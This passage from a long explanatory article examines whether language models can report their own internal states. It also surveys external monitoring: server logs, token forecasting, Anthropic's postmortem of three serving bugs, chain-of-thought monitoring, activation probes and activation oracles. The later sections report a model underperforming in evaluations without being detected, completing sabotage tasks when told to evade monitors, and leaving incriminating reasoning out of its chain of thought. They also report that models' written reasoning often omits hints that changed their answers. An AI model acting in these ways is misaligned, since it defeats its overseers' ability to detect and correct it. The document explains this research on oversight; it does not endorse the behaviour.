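The training preserved most other abilities. LFM2.5 scored 83.9% on school mathematics problems before training and between 79.9% and 84.0% after both stages, depending on the questions it had trained on. On MATH-500, a harder set, the version trained on all four routing questions fell from 87.8% to 77.0%. A version of Qwen3.6 that had completed only the first stage, on output questions, lost more, falling from 87.3% to 57.6% on the school problems. Geiping attributes such losses to poorly tuned training settings, which is plausible because other versions kept their scores.

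Learning to report entropy did not make the models better at judging whether their answers were right. On trivia questions, LFM2.5's calibration error was 0.199 before training and 0.181 after training on output questions, but its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.747. The version trained on intermediate layers did far worse, with a calibration error of 0.650 and accuracy of 39.0%, down from 68.5% before training. A model evidently doesn't start using entropy to decide when to hedge just because it can report it, though such a reading could in principle help.

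The training also did not produce a general ability to detect tampering. When Geiping injected concepts into the version trained on output questions, the model reported 20.6% of the injections, but it also reported an injection in 34.9% of the trials that had none. The training had made it more likely to report an injection whether or not there was one.

### When only rounding decides the route

The third criterion is the hardest to test, because the state has to change while the text stays the same. Expert routing makes this possible without artificial intervention. Rounding differs between processing a text alone and processing it in a batch, and this can reverse the order of two nearly tied experts. In LFM2.5, such reversals in most cases affected less than 1% of routing decisions.

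Geiping collected these cases and asked the trained model which expert had ranked highest. It usually named one of the two tied experts but was effectively guessing which. The results appear only in a chart. The model failed the third criterion because its report did not follow the change.

The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because in a near-tie there may be hardly anything to read. LFM2.5 runs its four highest-ranked experts and adds up their weighted outputs. If the top two are almost tied, both run with almost the same weight whichever ranks first, so later layers receive nearly the same sum and almost no information about the order.

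The result does suggest how the model answers ordinary routing questions. A router calculates its scores from the residual stream, and a trained network could learn to approximate that calculation from the activations that attention makes available to later tokens. The approximation would give the right expert when one score is clearly highest, but it could not distinguish two scores that differ only in their last digits. The model's report would still be based on internal states, but the model would recompute the routing decision rather than look up a record of it.

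In another test, Geiping forced the router to choose different experts. The models that had completed both stages still named the expert actually used more often than chance, except when the replacement for the top expert was completely random. This is some evidence that their reports depend on the routing and not only on the text, but it is hard to interpret because using the wrong experts also disrupts the computation that produces the report.

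### Explanations and reports of tampering

Another approach is to train a model to explain its computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using existing interpretability tools to produce the correct answers for training. Their models learned to describe what a feature in the network represents, how internal activations affect one another and which input tokens influenced an output. With tens of thousands of training examples, the models had some success on new questions.

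Unlike Geiping's study, this one compares a model trained to explain its own computations with a different model trained to explain the same computations. The first generally did better, even when the second was much more capable. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's privileged access to its own computations partly explains the results.

But the labels describe a frozen copy of the model, as Geiping points out, so strictly speaking, a trained model is explaining what it was like before training. In two of the three tasks, the researchers also feed the activations in question back to the model as input. The model then works more like an outside tool that translates activations into words than like a system reporting on a computation in progress.

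Training can also teach a model to detect changes to its activations. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected a vector into a model's activations on one sentence and trained the model to identify that sentence. The training examples came from the model's own altered forward passes. The training improved performance in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, with a negligible loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

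The researchers avoided yes-or-no questions because, in small models, the push towards "yes" correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with the push on factual questions whose answer was no. Since models can locate some perturbations without special training, the fine-tuning probably strengthens an existing ability. Geiping's questions, however, concern states that occur in normal operation. A model that has learned to locate injected vectors may still have nothing to report about the load of an ordinary calculation.

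### Readings for the harness

A reading of a model's state can be useful even if it never appears in the model's output. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a method called ZIP-RC, which predicts how well an answer will turn out and how many tokens it still needs. A model's vocabulary usually has unused entries, and the network computes a score for each of them in every forward pass. ZIP-RC trains the network to use these scores, which are normally ignored, for its forecast. For example, a hundred unused entries could hold a probability for every combination of ten levels of success and ten ranges of length.

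The forecast therefore arrives with every token and needs no extra pass or second model. The harness uses it to decide which unfinished answers to continue and whether to start new ones. It compares the options by a quantity that can be written as

U = E[best reward] − α · E[total computation] − β · E[waiting time]

where the reward measures the quality of an answer, E stands for the expected value, and α and β set the price of computation and delay.

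Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a 60% chance of being right, and another attempt is worth making only if it raises the chance that at least one is right by more than 10 percentage points. A second attempt raises that chance from 60% to 84%, so it is worth making. A third raises it only to 93.6%, a gain of 9.6 points, so the harness should stop at two. If the model's forecast for a single attempt is instead 95%, even a second attempt isn't worth making. Without a forecast for each problem, the harness has to use the same number of attempts for easy and hard problems.

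*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* reports up to 12% higher accuracy than a majority vote among several answers on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, with the same or less computation on average. The method depends on the attempts being different. If the first attempt has a 60% chance of success and a second would repeat its mistake, the chance stays at 60% and the extra computation is wasted.

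Unlike the token forecasts that agents write out in words, ZIP-RC's forecast comes straight from the final layer and can draw on the whole residual stream. Training can also compare it with how the answer actually ended. But this doesn't automatically enable the model to talk about the forecast. The unused entries that hold it never appear in the text, so when a user asks how much longer the answer will take, the model has no written forecast to consult unless the harness puts one into the context. Geiping similarly mentions a tool that agents could call to look up measurements of their own language model, and notes that developers usually don't provide one.

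### Showing a model its own activations as a score

A harness that can write a token count into the context can also write a measurement of the model's activations. Aoki and colleagues did this with a probe's score in the neurofeedback experiment described earlier, where models tried to raise the score while repeating a fixed sentence. In human neurofeedback, a person watches a circle that grows with a certain pattern of brain activity and learns by trial and error to enlarge it.

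The tests compared sessions that rewarded a high reading with sessions that rewarded a low one. Of 120 tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, either in the probe's reading or in the model's own classification of the sentence. The effects were small and varied between models, with significant results in 19 of 30 tests for Qwen3-8B but only 6 of 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B. If the models had learned a general form of self-control, it would probably appear more consistently.

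Feedback about internal states could still be useful despite this result, because the experimenters withheld the meaning of the score and did not let the models change their wording. An agent with a countdown knows what the number means and can respond by making fewer tool calls. Models do better when they know the target. Aoki and colleagues cite Lindsey's finding that a model told to think about an unrelated word while writing a fixed sentence can strengthen that word's representation in its activations.

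### Where a trained read-out would help

Counters in the context are better for budgeting, because the server already has exact token counts and times and can supply them as text. Training is useful for teaching a model to act on these numbers, as the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest. It is also useful for forecasts such as those of ZIP-RC, which no counter can provide.

Fault reporting is a better reason to train read-outs, since a user who sees only the conversation cannot tell whether something has disturbed the computation. But whoever trains the model to report its routing must already be able to read the routing to produce the labels. An operator with that access has little reason to rely on a report that is right 62.8% of the time. The report would be useful if it reached people without access to the internals, or if the model used the information to check its work or ask for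 help. Geiping's calibration results show no sign that a model learns to use the information this way on its own. Developers also have to weigh any benefit against the concern that a model that knows more about its own states may be harder to monitor.

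## Monitoring a model from outside

An operator can learn a good deal about a running model without asking it anything. The servers log every request, the transcript preserves what the model wrote, and anyone who has the weights can read the activations. Fewer people have access to the transcripts than to the logs, and fewer still to the activations. But a probe that reads activations takes far less compute than a second model that reads the transcript.

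### The server's records

For each request, the customer gets token counts and can time the response. The provider also sees how long the request waited, which machines ran it and how busy they were. These records take very little effort to collect, and they establish what resources a finished job used. They don't show whether the answer was good, since a wrong answer can leave the same record as a right one.

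Records of finished runs can also stand in for agents' forecasts of their own token use, which are often poor. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, predict from such records how many tokens an agent still needs, without calling a language model. The hard part is that every later call rereads what earlier calls added to the context. TokenCast splits the rest of a run into the stretch of work under way and the calls after it, and the cost of those later calls is

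C = n(L + g) + b

where L is the length of the input when the current stretch begins, g is the text that the stretch will add, n is the number of calls that follow, and b is whatever those calls use beyond that baseline, such as their own output. If L is 10,000 tokens, g is 8,000, n is 5 and b is 24,000, the later calls cost 114,000 tokens. Of these, 40,000 come from rereading the same 8,000 tokens five times.

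Decision-tree models trained on finished runs estimate these terms. Another model predicts the remaining total directly, and a correction step combines the two forecasts. TokenCast makes a new forecast after every call. On the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, all the forecasts for one run took a total of 33 milliseconds on average.

Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on 11,712 runs by six models. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, TokenCast's average error before a run started was 144,000 tokens, hardly better than the 152,000 of the agent's own forecast. When forecasts were updated after completed calls, TokenCast's error for the remaining tokens was 80,000, compared with 126,000 for the agent's. The pattern held across models and tasks, with TokenCast on average 2.2% worse than the best rival method in each case before the start and 27.8% better after completed calls.

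A record of the run therefore helps most after the run has started. TokenCast's ranges were also better calibrated than the agent's. On a set of repeated tasks, the 90% ranges it gave before the start contained the true total 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agent's own ranges. Any customer who keeps run records could build such a forecaster.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models, not to the models' weights.

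One bug, introduced on August 5, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers misrouted more of them, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same server as the first question, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

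Another fault began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

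The last bug was in the step that picks the next token. Before sampling, the software narrows the vocabulary to the most probable tokens. The model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) could switch some operations to 32 bits. Parts of the program then got different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes excluded that token.

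Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. It affected Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests.

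Complaints led Anthropic to the bugs. The first ones, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the increase to that day's routing change. For the last bug, engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error, then ran the same code on ordinary processors and got correct results. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the related change there as a precaution.

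Anthropic normally checks its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and tries them on a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks weren't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer can contain a corrupted token and still pass a test. The evaluations were noisy, and three bugs with different symptoms on different platforms looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the live system, where a routing error can show up.

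Nowhere does the postmortem mention asking Claude whether something was wrong, or any sign that Claude had noticed.

### What self-diagnosis would have required

Claude could have reported a fault only if the fault had changed something that a later forward pass could read. The token-picking bug occurred after the last layer. The network computed the right probabilities and the software then discarded the most likely token, so nothing in that pass could detect the error. The next pass, however, received an unlikely token. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude usually disowned a word that someone else had put into its reply, so it might have disowned some of these tokens too.

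A single conversation doesn't contain enough evidence to reveal a bug that occasionally removes the most likely token, however well the model can read its own predictions, because a working sampler also picks less likely tokens. Suppose an answer has 1,000 positions where the most likely token has a probability of 90%. A working sampler picks something else about 100 times, give or take 9. If the bug removes the most likely token 1% of the time, it adds about 9 more, which is within the normal variation. Over a million such positions, the normal count is 100,000, give or take 300, and the bug adds about 9,000. An operator who logs token probabilities across many conversations would see that immediately.

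Detecting the Thai characters required no self-knowledge, because anyone reading the answer could see them. The model could also have detected them once they were in its context, but a simple program can do the same. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

Misrouting is harder for a model to detect. Anthropic doesn't explain how the long-context configuration made answers worse. If it altered the activations, it probably did so throughout the request, so the model had no unaffected passage for comparison. The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested did less well without such a comparison. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, creates the same difficulty because the damage is present at every token. To detect either problem, the model would need some internal standard of what its activations are normally like.

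It would also need a low rate of false alarms, because most requests are fine. A model might report 66% of faults and raise a false alarm in 12.6% of conversations without one. Both rates are within the range that Fornasiere and colleagues measured for very strong dropout, and a real fault might be much weaker. If 0.8% of requests were affected, 100,000 requests would produce 528 true reports and about 12,500 false ones, so only 4% of the alarms would be real.

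Such reports could still be useful in aggregate. The alarm rate would rise from 12.6% to about 13.0% when 0.8% of requests were affected, and to about 21% in the worst hour. An operator who knew the normal rate could treat the rise as a reason to investigate, as Anthropic eventually did with its users' complaints.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading the transcript takes more work than counting its tokens, and usually means paying for a second model to process all the text. That model receives the request, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the reasoning, and returns a judgement such as "unauthorised action". Customers have the visible transcript, but providers often withhold the full reasoning.

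A model's written reasoning is useful evidence because long calculations tend to leave traces in it. The record is partial, since each forward pass also does work that never appears in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning but warns that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile.

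Researchers can plant something that affects a model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

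At such rates, a model's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that the hint had no influence. Suppose a hint influenced half of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in 25% of those cases and never in the others. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that it had an influence falls only from 50% to 43%. But counting mentions may be too strict a test. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures.

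Showing a monitor more of a model's reasoning can also make it worse at detecting violations. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation, but it missed 51% when it also received the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A persuasive justification may have misled the monitor, or two models from one family may share blind spots. In other experiments, the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

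OpenAI now relies mainly on the model's alignment for protection and treats monitoring as an additional layer, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra. It still monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions and can halt a task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

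The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary tests. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

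The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

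### Probes in production

A probe reads the activations directly, whatever the model writes. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use such classifiers in their products, mainly to catch dangerous requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a layer near the middle of the network. The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores:

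score = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is a set of learned weights and n is the number of tokens. An operator picks a threshold and acts on any prompt that scores above it.

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because a short request barely affects the result. If someone hides a 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of code, the request's tokens make up only about one nine-thousandth of the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore take weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and use the highest. This can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless passage to score high. One design based on maximum scores flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts, while the design they selected flagged 1.2%.

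The table compares three probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acts as a monitor that reads the prompt. The figures come from test sets, not live traffic.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
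| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe does about as well as the language model on direct requests and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It does much worse when another model has rewritten the attack as a story, a kind of prompt the probe was not trained on. An operator can combine the two by using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest to the language model. This combination had a lower error than the language model alone while sending on fewer than 10% of prompts, though the margins of error were wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

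*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55.

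In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. In a separate test, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attacks when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. That probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

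A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations it reads. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on all 46 layers of a network with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, which needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

OpenAI added its own activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. An operator could use the same design to estimate uncertainty by training a probe on right and wrong answers, as Miao and Ungar did. But a probe detects only what was labeled in its training data. One trained on weapons questions would not have detected Anthropic's three bugs, and training one to detect misrouted requests would have required examples of misrouting before anyone knew about the problem.

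### Models that read activations

Decoder models are meant to answer questions nobody trained a probe for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input, along with a question in ordinary language. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the software adds one activation vector v to the decoder's own activation h at each placeholder:

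h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a vector. Dividing v by its own size removes that size from the input, much as normalisation does inside a network. An Activation Oracle can therefore say something about what an activation represents, but it cannot measure how large the vector was.

Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words before or after the point where the researchers took the activations. Training took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on a newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

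Karvonen and colleagues tested the decoder on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The decoder named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It scored 59%, compared with 52%, on secret instructions that a model followed without revealing them. An auditor who relied on one answer about a secret word would still usually be wrong.

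*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that the decoders invent details and give answers too vague to check. They may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which anyone with the transcript could do without a decoder. The same problem arises with models' self-reports. Better training data and activations from several layers reduced the invented details and the vagueness but did not eliminate either.

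Some of the decoders also tend to answer "no". In a test for flattery, an Activation Oracle based on Qwen was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

Asking a question repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. On the secret words, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, up from 46.6% without the filter.

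A decoder given the activations from the last 50 tokens scored 2.1 out of 5 at explaining why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, which was better than the model's own explanation from the full text. Extra training never made the decoders better than simple linear probes on narrow questions with known labels.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original checks the description without human labels, but only indirectly, because a description could help rebuild the activation and still contain false statements.

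Finding information with a probe or decoder does not show that the model used it. Ferrara's probes, for example, detected changes that the models' answers did not reflect. To show that information affects the output, someone has to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did with stored confidence. This requires access to the weights, which for most commercial models only the developer has. Karvonen and colleagues could include Claude Haiku 3.5 in their study because several of them work at Anthropic.

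Outsiders can still run a cruder version of the test by changing the input. If they suspect that a hint, a user's stated opinion or a line in a document swayed an answer, they can sample several answers with that text and several without it. A consistent difference shows that the text affected the answer, regardless of the model's own explanation. This method detects only influences that someone has thought to test.

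### Which source answers which question

A self-report deserves more weight when an operator has checked similar reports against outcomes, and less when a direct measurement exists.

| Oversight question | Best available source | Weight of a self-report |
|---|---|---|
| What did this task cost? | Usage record and server log | None if the record exists; a model can only repeat or estimate it |
| What will the rest of the task cost? | Forecast from records of similar runs, updated after each call | Some before the work starts, little afterwards |
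| Is there a fault in the system? | Continuous tests on live servers, comparisons between machines, user complaints | A rise in reported problems is a reason to investigate; "everything is normal" counts for almost nothing |
| How likely is this answer to be right? | An independent check; failing that, the model's past accuracy at the same stated confidence, agreement between samples, or a probe | Moderate, mainly for ranking similar answers |
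| Did something hidden influence the answer? | Repeated runs with the suspected influence removed; with the weights, changes to the activations, using probes and decoders for leads | An admission is worth following up; a denial or silence counts for little |
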